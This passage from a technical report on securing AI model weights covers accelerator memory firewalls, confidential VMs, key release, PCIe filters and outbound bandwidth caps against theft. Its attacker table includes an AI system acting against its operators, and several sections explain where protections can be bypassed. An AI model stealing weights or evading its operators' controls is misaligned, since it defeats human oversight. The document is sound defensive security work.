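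One reason is that many companies had to change their products. AMD worked with partners for several years to develop and ratify the protocol, and also had to build support for it into its processors. Device makers had to build devices that let a virtual machine lock the settings for memory mapping, caching and DMA, and that report any tampering with those settings. According to Solomon, the protocol also changed parts of the earlier PCIe encryption standard, so companies that had already implemented that standard had to recheck their designs.

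Operating systems also needed time to add support for encrypted PCIe links. In a message on LWN, a site about Linux development, a developer reported that the core code was ready. The developers still wanted at least one hardware vendor's code in time for Linux 6.19.

A memory firewall should avoid some of these delays because one accelerator vendor could build it alone, without a new processor from Intel or AMD. But that vendor will have to write much of the specification itself, whereas vendors implementing TDISP had a detailed one to work from.

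Both histories support the claim that this kind of protection takes several years. They also suggest that buyers should negotiate for software as firmly as for hardware. A buyer who negotiates for the hardware but forgets the driver and support for linked accelerators could receive protected chips and wait another year or more to use them.

### A national sprint

Nevo wants the US government to shorten the wait with a coordinated two-to-three-year programme. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead it. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund or collaborate on hardware security work with AI and chip companies. The aim is to have the technology ready for government or industry to adopt quickly if needed.

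For hardware, Nevo sets a minimum of Technology Readiness Level 5. On the nine-level scale that US agencies use, this means engineers have shown a component working in realistic conditions, which is still well short of a product. If the sprint began now and reached level 5 in late 2029, and a vendor only then started on the architecture, machines would be installed in the second half of 2032 on the optimistic schedule.

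The sprint would help more if vendors took part from the start and designed the firewall into a commercial chip during the research. Graphcore's ITX has already run on manufactured silicon, so access control may need more engineering than research. Public money could make a bigger difference to tamper protection and side-channel defences, where commercial chips are further behind.

Two of Nevo's other proposals could help sooner. The government has been reluctant to share its anti-tamper technology, but it could license it to chip companies. It could also set up specialised laboratories for attacking AI hardware, which would give buyers independent results during qualification. IAPS makes a smaller request, for two new DARPA programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

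### Ways to get there sooner

Changing the firmware is probably the fastest route for a chip that already has suitable circuits. Dhar and colleagues did this on Huawei's Ascend 910A, whose memory-management unit could already block requests from the host. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also block the host in hardware, so new firmware might let the owner of the weights exchange keys directly with the GPU. NVIDIA took seven months to go from early access to general release on the H100. A vendor with a working prototype could perhaps ship such an update within a year, by late 2027.

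That would take control of the rules away from the host, and the firmware might also check the order of kernels. The firmware could not add encryption engines for HBM or fast links, install tamper sensors, or guard a path that the existing circuits leave open. The buyer also cannot make the change alone, because the manufacturer has to sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne add that outsiders may find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to audit than a separate component built for the purpose.

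Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks. It would monitor memory traffic and attest to what the accelerator had run, for example by recording snapshots of memory or rechecking random parts of a computation. Because leading accelerators share the HBM standard, one design could serve several vendors. The chiplet's position inside the package would make it hard to tamper with.

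The proposal covers monitoring but not blocking reads. A chiplet in that position would have access to the address of each request, but on today's designs it could not distinguish a compute core's requests from the host's. An alarm would not help much, since copying the whole memory takes about three seconds. If the HBM were encrypted, the chiplet would receive only ciphertext unless the accelerator shared its keys, which would add the chiplet to the trusted computing base.

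The monitor might not arrive sooner than a firewall either. Each HBM stack already has a logic chip at its base, and Patel and colleagues report that custom versions of this chip will come with HBM4, the next generation of HBM. Building the monitor into a custom base chip seems easier than adding another layer, because the stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall and, if each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, one more step would ruin about 1% of stacks. Patel and colleagues also report that HBM failures are already the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centers, so any new part would need long testing.

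Laboratories that design their own chips have the strongest position because they can put the firewall into the requirements, skip the contract talks, and decide who signs the firmware. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, and Patel and colleagues mention OpenAI among the companies working on custom HBM. In the schedule above, such a laboratory would save three months in the optimistic case and 18 months in the slow one, which moves installation to August 2029 or August 2031.

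A laboratory that designs its own accelerator would still need the same factories, memory and packaging as an established chipmaker. A team building its first accelerator is also probably more likely to need a respin than an experienced one. The laboratory may save more time by requiring fewer features. A chip that only has to run a few known models can use simple region registers and a short list of approved programs, which leaves less to design and verify.

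### What the buyer must do at each stage

Thiergart and colleagues want the vendor to test at every stage after the design and keep evidence of the results. They also want the vendor's subcontractors to accept the same security terms. For an accelerator, those subcontractors would include the companies that make and package the memory. The buyer needs to check this work as it happens, because a mistake becomes more expensive to fix with each stage.

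| Stage | What the buyer must do | How a missed stage shows |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Put every path to block, the acceptance tests and the right to return chips into the contract | The vendor delivers a chip that needs a processor TEE and has still met its contract |
| Architecture | Get a list of every unit that can reach HBM, with the circuit that checks it | A copy engine has no source label, or a link has no encryption |
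| Logic design | Review the default permissions, the reset order and who can write the table | A reset leaves memory open, and firmware cannot fix it |
| Verification | Agree on what the vendor must prove, and attack the design on an emulator | Testers find the leak in finished chips, almost a year later |
| Tape-out | Tie a payment to passing the security tests | The vendor's list of known faults includes ways around the firewall |
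| Fabrication and packaging | Keep reference samples and records of who handled the chips | Inspectors have nothing to compare with a suspicious chip |
| First silicon and respin | Try to read a fake model through every path, and insist on a respin if a leak needs one | The fix depends on the host's driver |
| Qualification | Test the final firmware and driver on a full group of linked accelerators | One accelerator works, but the model needs six |
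| Volume production | Test a sample and check the attestation of every chip | Chips with old firmware reach the data center |
| Installation | Record each chip's identity key and load a fake model first | The owner cannot tell an installed chip from an impostor |

The best time to decide whether to rely on the new chip is the end of the architecture phase, which is June 2027 in the optimistic schedule. If the vendor cannot show by then which circuit will check each unit's requests, the buyer should assume that this generation will not have a complete firewall and start negotiating for the next generation.

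## Protecting weights in the meantime with existing chips

Even on the optimistic schedule, no accelerators with a full memory firewall will arrive before November 2029. Until then, operators have to run valuable models on chips that either leave HBM open to the host or rely on the host's processor to block access. An operator would probably start with the host's software, which it already controls. It could then add hardware between the host and the accelerator, and limit how fast data can leave the site in case the other protections fail. The deployment times below are rough estimates for an operator that starts in October 2026.

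### A smaller host

An ordinary AI server runs a general-purpose operating system with remote login, monitoring agents and many libraries the model never uses. A flaw in any of them could give an intruder control of the host, and with it the accelerator's memory. The easiest protection is to remove as much of this software as possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends starting from an empty image, adding only what the model loader needs, and auditing every library that remains. The same loader can run many models, so it contains no secrets and should rarely need to change.

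The host should also run only approved software. Under control CM-7(5) of the draft SL5 standard, systems in a Weight Enclave run only software that the organisation has tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding there. Researchers can still test new code in the wider SL5 network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. The ban will be inconvenient when a server fails, because engineers can't log in to it and experiment. They would have to reproduce the fault elsewhere, preferably with a less valuable model.

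A signature doesn't show that the image matches the source code reviewers read. An attacker who controls the build machine can add malicious code while compiling a clean program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging, or an attacker could add the code at that last step. The build tools need checking too. Their paper cites a 2016 talk about enclave tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace them.

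An operator could have a minimal signed image within one to three months. It mainly stops remote intruders who depend on flaws in the software it removes. The operator still has to trust the remaining operating system, the driver, the hypervisor and the people who sign the images. Requiring two people to approve each image, as the SL5 draft does for privileged operations on weights, hinders a malicious administrator. But one serious flaw in the remaining software still exposes all the weights.

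### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

A confidential virtual machine limits the damage from such a flaw in the hypervisor or the host's operating system. It also lets the owner withhold the decryption key until the machine has proved what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the following procedure for weights that have their own data key, which is protected by a second key held by a key service.

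1. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public half in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
3. The key service checks the report's signature and confirms that the image is on the approved list.
4. The service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
5. The virtual machine recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

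The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, but anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit its policy to grant themselves access. Running the service on the owner's machines avoids this, but the owner then has to build it securely and validate the reports correctly. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the keys to stay inside a TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic take to mean running the key service there as well. Some cloud enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory. The owner would then need a second instance in case the first lost power.

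The key service can stay offline most of the time. A server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks needs the key for only a few minutes, so the owner can connect the service for each load and disconnect it afterwards. This also makes unexpected requests for the key easier to notice.

Old images carry the same risk as old firmware, so the owner has to remove retired ones from the approved list promptly. The service must also reject machines in debug mode.

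Encryption can also go wrong because the weights are so large. AES-GCM can safely encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single message, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that owners are more likely to exceed a cipher's limits with weights than with most other data, especially if they encrypt many models with the same key.

### Native support and bridging

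The virtual machine still has to pass the weights to the accelerator. How safely it can do this depends on whether the accelerator has its own protections.

With native support, the accelerator isolates its memory, decrypts data itself and signs attestation reports. In the stronger version, used by Graphcore's ITX and Huawei's GuardAIn, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host just forwards ciphertext. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the weaker version, in which a confidential virtual machine handles the plaintext first. An operator that already owns suitable servers could probably deploy native support in three to six months, mostly spent on testing.

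This should stop an intruder or administrator who controls the host but cannot get into the virtual machine. The owner has to trust the processor's TEE, the GPU and all the software in the virtual machine. The protection fails if someone exploits a flaw in that software or uses physical access to attack the processor's memory.

Bridging extends the processor's TEE to include an accelerator that lacks native TEE support. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do it. The processor or hypervisor can allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for that traffic. It can also make part of the accelerator's memory write-only from outside, so that the TEE can deliver the weights but nobody on the host can read them back. This write-only restriction is similar to one rule of a memory firewall, but an attacker who controls the processor or hypervisor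 enforcing it can remove it.

The simpler way is to treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE and assign the accelerator to it. This needs no special handling, but it puts an entire operating system and its services inside the protected boundary. Using a minimal image reduces the number of programs that could expose the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because the data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. They add that a secure solution needs isolation inside the accelerator, with its debugging and monitoring features turned off. On a chip without native support, the operator may have no reliable way to check that the isolation works or that those features are off.

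Bridging can keep out other programs on the host and some administrators. If the hypervisor enforces it, the customer also has to trust whoever runs the hypervisor, which for rented machines is the cloud company. Amazon designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access to customers' data, and an outside firm reviewed that design. The review is useful evidence because customers can't easily verify the claim themselves, but they still have to trust Amazon's hardware and software. Bridging would probably take three to six months where the platform supports it.

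### A filter in front of an unmodified accelerator

A separate device on the PCIe link can add encryption that the accelerator lacks. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that sits between the host and an unmodified accelerator and checks every PCIe packet in both directions. A small program in a confidential virtual machine encrypts data for the controller, so the accelerator's usual driver and the AI software can stay the same.

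The controller treats a transfer of weights as follows.

1. The driver prepares the transfer, and the added program encrypts the weights into a buffer that the host can read.
2. The controller reads each packet's header, which gives the type of request, the sender, the destination and the memory address.
3. A first table of rules blocks requests from anyone except the authorised virtual machine.
4. A second table uses the address and type of request to choose how to handle the packet. The controller decrypts packets that carry weights and checks that nobody has altered them.
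5. The controller sends the plaintext to the accelerator over a short internal link. Results return the same way, and the controller encrypts them before they reach the host.

The controller checks commands for tampering without encrypting them, and can confirm that they set the accelerator's registers to safe values. It passes interrupts straight through. When a job ends, the controller can cold-restart the accelerator to clear its memory. Operators should test whether this works on each type of accelerator, since HBM may keep its contents if the power never goes off completely.

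The rules are encrypted in transit, and only authorised users can change them, through the virtual machine. The host can therefore deliver new rules but not write its own. Each rule takes 32 bytes, and the prototype reserves 4 KB for them, enough for 128 rules.

A hostile device might forge the sender's identity in a packet header. Wang and colleagues argue that a forged packet would fail the integrity check because the attacker lacks the key. That argument is clearest for writes, since a read request carries no data to check. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the controller encrypts every reply containing protected memory, regardless of which device appears to have requested it.

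The researchers built the controller on an FPGA and tested it with five accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100 and chips from Tenstorrent and Enflame. This is good evidence that one filter can work with several vendors' products. The software added to the virtual machine is about 3,100 lines long.

| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, one request at a time | 0.05% to 0.71% |
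| The same model, 24 to 96 requests at a time | 5.15% to 5.67% |
| Nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters | 0.02% to 4.76% |
| Llama 2, delay before the first token | 0.60% to 6.13% |

The paper gives 5.67% as its highest overhead, but in one of its measurements the delay before the first token increased by 6.13%. The low figures also depend on careful batching. Without it, the virtual machine and the controller exchanged so many small messages that a response took roughly eight to ten times as long.

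ccAI mainly stops attackers who control the host or tap the PCIe link. The operator has to trust the processor's TEE, the controller and the accelerator's firmware. To protect the plaintext on the internal link, Wang and colleagues would put the controller and accelerator in a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, and include the sensors' readings in the attestation report. An intruder who gets into the virtual machine can still misuse the accelerator, as on NVIDIA's GPUs.

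The prototype connects one accelerator to one virtual machine, so it can't hold the trillion-parameter model from the example. Even at two bits per parameter, that model would take up 250 GB, more than the 192 GB of HBM on one accelerator. The researchers expect that a later version could serve several accelerators. Since the design uses an FPGA rather than a new chip, a company could perhaps turn it into a product in one to two years, but it would first have to make the design work with several accelerators.

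### A security controller for a rack

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara et al., 2024) describes a design that covers several devices at once. Each rack has a security controller, which shares a tamper-detecting container with accelerators and storage drives that have no TEE. The design treats everything outside the container as potentially hostile, including the cloud company's management software.

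A user submits a list of the devices a job needs. The controller resets those devices to their factory settings, collects attestation reports and agrees on a key for the job. It records the key and the assigned devices in a routing table. Encrypted data from a confidential virtual machine arrives at one side of the controller, which decrypts it and places it in a plaintext buffer on the other side. Each device can read only its own part of that buffer.

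Two devices behind the same controller can exchange data without encryption if the routing table assigns them to the same job. Traffic between controllers in different racks is encrypted. When the job ends, the controller cuts power to its devices before offering them to anyone else.

The data-handling hardware is small. Dhar and colleagues laid it out for an older 28-nanometre manufacturing process, where it takes up 0.46 mm² and carries 12.96 GB/s. They do not report manufacturing a chip, and they ran the attestation functions separately on an FPGA.

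The controller increased running time by an average of 1.5% to 5% in tests of file storage, a database and image classification. The tests combined real machines with simulations. The image classification test, for example, used a real accelerator development kit and a simulated storage drive. The largest overhead in that test was 5.3%, for a small image classifier, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

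The paper also reports that one controller could serve 2,236 accelerators. The researchers calculated this from the low data rate of one image-recognition model, and they note that the number of PCIe lanes would limit how many devices an operator could connect.

One such controller could deliver the trillion-parameter model's weights in about 77 seconds, which is fast enough for a server that loads them once. It would be far too slow for traffic between accelerators, where a 900 GB/s link is about 69 times as fast. The design can combine several controller circuits, but an operator would need dozens to avoid slowing the model down.

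This controller is designed to resist a hostile cloud company with physical access, a stronger attacker than ordinary host filters are built to stop. The user has to trust the controller, the container's sensors and the processor's TEE. Dhar and colleagues' design also needs a small change to the device driver, and their threat model excludes side-channel attacks. No chip has been manufactured, so a product is probably two to three years away and would arrive only shortly before the first memory firewalls might.

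### Paths around an external filter

A filter on the PCIe link does not cover the fast links between accelerators, the management bus or the debug port, so each of these needs its own protection.

ccAI does not yet support SXM, the connector that many of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs use instead of a standard PCIe card slot. Wang and colleagues say that support would require an open format for the data on the connection, with headers that their controller could read. An operator who already owns servers with SXM GPUs therefore can't add the filter without the vendor's help.

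The operator could close some of these gaps by sealing a whole group of accelerators in one enclosure. The fast links between accelerators would stay inside it, and only the connections to the host would need filters. This is close to the rack design, except that the accelerators would keep their direct links. It seems the most promising form of external filter for a large model, but neither paper tested it.

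An external filter also can't control what happens inside the chip. It can't check a kernel's signature when the kernel starts, or stop one program on the accelerator from reading another's memory. Running only one model on each accelerator avoids the second problem. To limit which kernels run, the operator can use the fused programs described earlier, but has to rely on the virtual machine to submit only those.

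### Changing the network card

A filter could also run on the network card, since most stolen data would have to leave the server through it. An operator could modify the card's firmware to send data only to approved machines, encrypt that data and limit the transfer rate. The card would need its own keys and would have to reject new firmware from the host.

The change makes it harder for an intruder to move a copy of the weights to another machine, though the host can still read HBM. It could also protect traffic between servers that share a model, because the card can encrypt data leaving one server so that only another approved card can decrypt it.

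Some network cards already contain programmable processors, so a vendor might be able to provide suitable firmware within about a year. The operator would have to trust that firmware and the vendor's signing key. The protection fails if data can leave the server by another route, such as a second card or the management controller's own network port. It also offers little protection against a cloud company that can replace the card. A modified card is therefore more useful as an extra barrier inside the Weight Enclave than as the main limit on what leaves it.

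### Capping what leaves the Weight Enclave

An operator can also assume that an intruder will eventually read the weights, and limit how fast they can be sent out. Control SC-7(10) of the SL5 draft requires a physical limit on the speed of outbound traffic from a Weight Enclave. The limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft.

The time needed to send a copy is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

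| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 320 kbit/s | 289 days |

The last limit is enough for a fairly busy language model. A model that produces 10,000 four-byte tokens a second needs 10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 bits a second for its answers. A thief who used the entire connection would still need more than nine months to copy the weights.

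That delay gives monitoring time to work. At 320 kbit/s, only 2.4 MB can leave in a minute and about 3.5 GB in a day, or 0.35% of the model. A week-long investigation would therefore finish long before an attacker could copy the whole model.

The hardware itself has to impose the limit, because anyone who takes over an ordinary router can change its speed setting. The slowest common form of Ethernet runs at 10 Mbit/s, which is too fast, so the operator would need a purpose-built device or a slow serial connection. Neither is difficult to make, and a site could probably have a tested limit in three to six months. The limit works with any accelerator and needs no help from the chip vendor.

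The operator has to trust that the capped connection is the only way data can leave. A forgotten maintenance line or a smuggled storage drive would bypass the cap. A courier who carries out one 1 TB drive a day moves data at an average of 93 Mbit/s, almost 300 times as fast as the capped connection. The SL5 draft therefore allows people into its secure areas only in pairs or under escort.

The cap also protects large files much better than small ones. A 32-byte encryption key could leave in less than a millisecond. If encrypted copies of the weights are in ordinary cloud storage, a thief could download one and would then need only the key from the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow encrypted weights to be stored at a lower level of security, which is reasonable if the key is safe. An operator that relies on the cap should keep every copy inside the enclave or make sure the key never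 leaves protected hardware.

### How small models and large outputs weaken the cap

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the operator needs other controls. They don't specify the limits, which should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker.

Developers often store a model with fewer bits per parameter so that it needs less memory. This usually lowers its quality, but it also reduces the amount a thief has to send, so an owner should calculate the cap from the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. ccAI's tests included a model with 83 billion parameters at two bits each, which shows that a model compressed this much can run, but they did not measure the quality of its answers.

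| Model and output | Size of the copy | Outbound limit | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits, 10,000 tokens a second | 1 TB | 320 kbit/s | 289 days |
| The same model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 320 kbit/s | 145 days |
| The same model at 2 bits | 250 GB | 320 kbit/s | 72 days |
| 100 billion parameters at 4 bits | 50 GB | 320 kbit/s | 14 days |
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits, one million tokens a second | 1 TB | 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
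| A 1 TB model that produces 100 video streams at 5 Mbit/s each | 1 TB | 500 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours |

The number of users matters as much as the size of the model. A public service with a hundred times as much output needs a limit a hundred times as high, but the weights stay the same size. The limit therefore suits a laboratory that uses its most valuable model internally, which is the main case the SL5 draft addresses. It gives much less protection to a company that serves the same model to millions of people from one enclave. If several sites hold the same model, the owner should add up their limits, because each site could leak a different part.

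An operator can calculate the bandwidth cap from the delay it wants. For a 500 GB copy to take at least a year, the cap must be no higher than about 127 kbit/s, which is enough for about 4,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs only 17 bits per token, so a more efficient encoding could raise that to about 7,500.

Sending less data out of the enclave would slow theft further. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they leave. If four-fifths of the 10,000 tokens are reasoning that users never need, the output falls to 64 kbit/s and stealing 1 TB takes almost four years. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less valuable model outside the enclave could carry out.

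Packet overhead can use up most of the bandwidth allowance. If a server sends each four-byte token in its own packet with 60 bytes of addressing information, every token takes 64 bytes. The cap would then have to rise to about 5 Mbit/s, and an attacker could steal the weights in 18 days. Sending several tokens in each packet avoids most of this overhead but slightly delays the answer.

Training is harder to do under a cap. Checkpoints have to stay inside the enclave, and each enclave must be in one building. Two sites that train a model together would have to exchange large updates on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the drives could be exchanged daily, but acknowledge that such training may prove infeasible.

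### Which attackers each option stops

The table compares the options with the attackers described at the start, including an AI system that acts against its operators.

| Option | Remote intruder or AI system | Malicious administrator | Cloud operator | State with physical access | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal signed image | Leaves fewer ways in | Helps if two people approve each image | No protection | No protection | 1 to 3 months |
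| Confidential virtual machine, native support | Stops control of the host alone | Stops administrators who cannot log in to the virtual machine | Helps, except against physical attacks | Little protection | 3 to 6 months |
| Confidential virtual machine, bridged | Helps if the enforcing layer is sound | Partial | Weak if the operator controls the hypervisor | No protection | 3 to 6 months |
| External filter | Stops control of the host alone | Stops administrators who cannot log in to the virtual machine | Helps if the hardware is in a sealed container | Partial, through tamper sensors | 1 to 3 years |
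| Modified network card | Slows removal from the server | Partial | Weak | No protection | About 1 year |
| Outbound cap | Delays theft by months if outputs are small | The same, but does not stop drives | Only if the owner controls the connection | Does not stop drives | 3 to 6 months |

Most operators should combine a confidential virtual machine with a cap on outbound bandwidth, because they fail in different ways. A flaw in the virtual machine's software may expose the weights, but the cap still limits how fast they can be sent out. A forgotten network connection may let data bypass the cap, but an intruder who controls only the host still cannot read the weights.

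### One combination for a single site

Suppose a laboratory wants to run the trillion-parameter model for its own researchers in a building it controls. Each of its servers has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, all assigned to one confidential virtual machine. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. The weights take up 1,000 GB and leave 128 GB for working data, which may limit how many long conversations each server can handle.

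The laboratory builds a minimal image without remote login, and two teams compile it separately to check that the results match. A couple of engineers bring the encrypted weights into the enclave on a drive. No other copy of the finished model remains outside. The key service runs inside the enclave and stays offline except when the weights are being loaded. Two people must connect it, and it releases the key only after checking the reports from the processor and all eight GPUs.

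The model produces 50,000 tokens a second across the site. Four-fifths of them are reasoning that stays inside the site, so 10,000 tokens a second have to leave, which takes 320 kbit/s. The laboratory caps outbound traffic at 400 kbit/s to leave room for packet headers and security logs. At that speed, sending out a full copy of the weights would take 231 days, and a 4-bit version would take 116 days.

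An intruder who takes over the host finds only ciphertext in the host's memory. If the intruder then discovers a flaw in the virtual machine, they can copy the weights from the GPUs in seconds, but they can send at most 4.3 GB a day out of the enclave. The monitoring system compares the outbound traffic with the number of answers the model should have produced. Even if the staff needed a week to understand an alarm, the intruder would have at most 30 GB, or 6% of the 4-bit version of the weights.

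A malicious administrator has the same problem over the network, and the two-person rule makes it harder to carry a drive out. The laboratory also has to erase or destroy old drives, since any of them might hold decrypted weights.

This site could be running by about April 2027 if the building is already secure. A state that recruits both people on a shift could still carry the weights out on a drive. Hopper also doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs, so the laboratory depends on locked racks and guards to prevent tapping.
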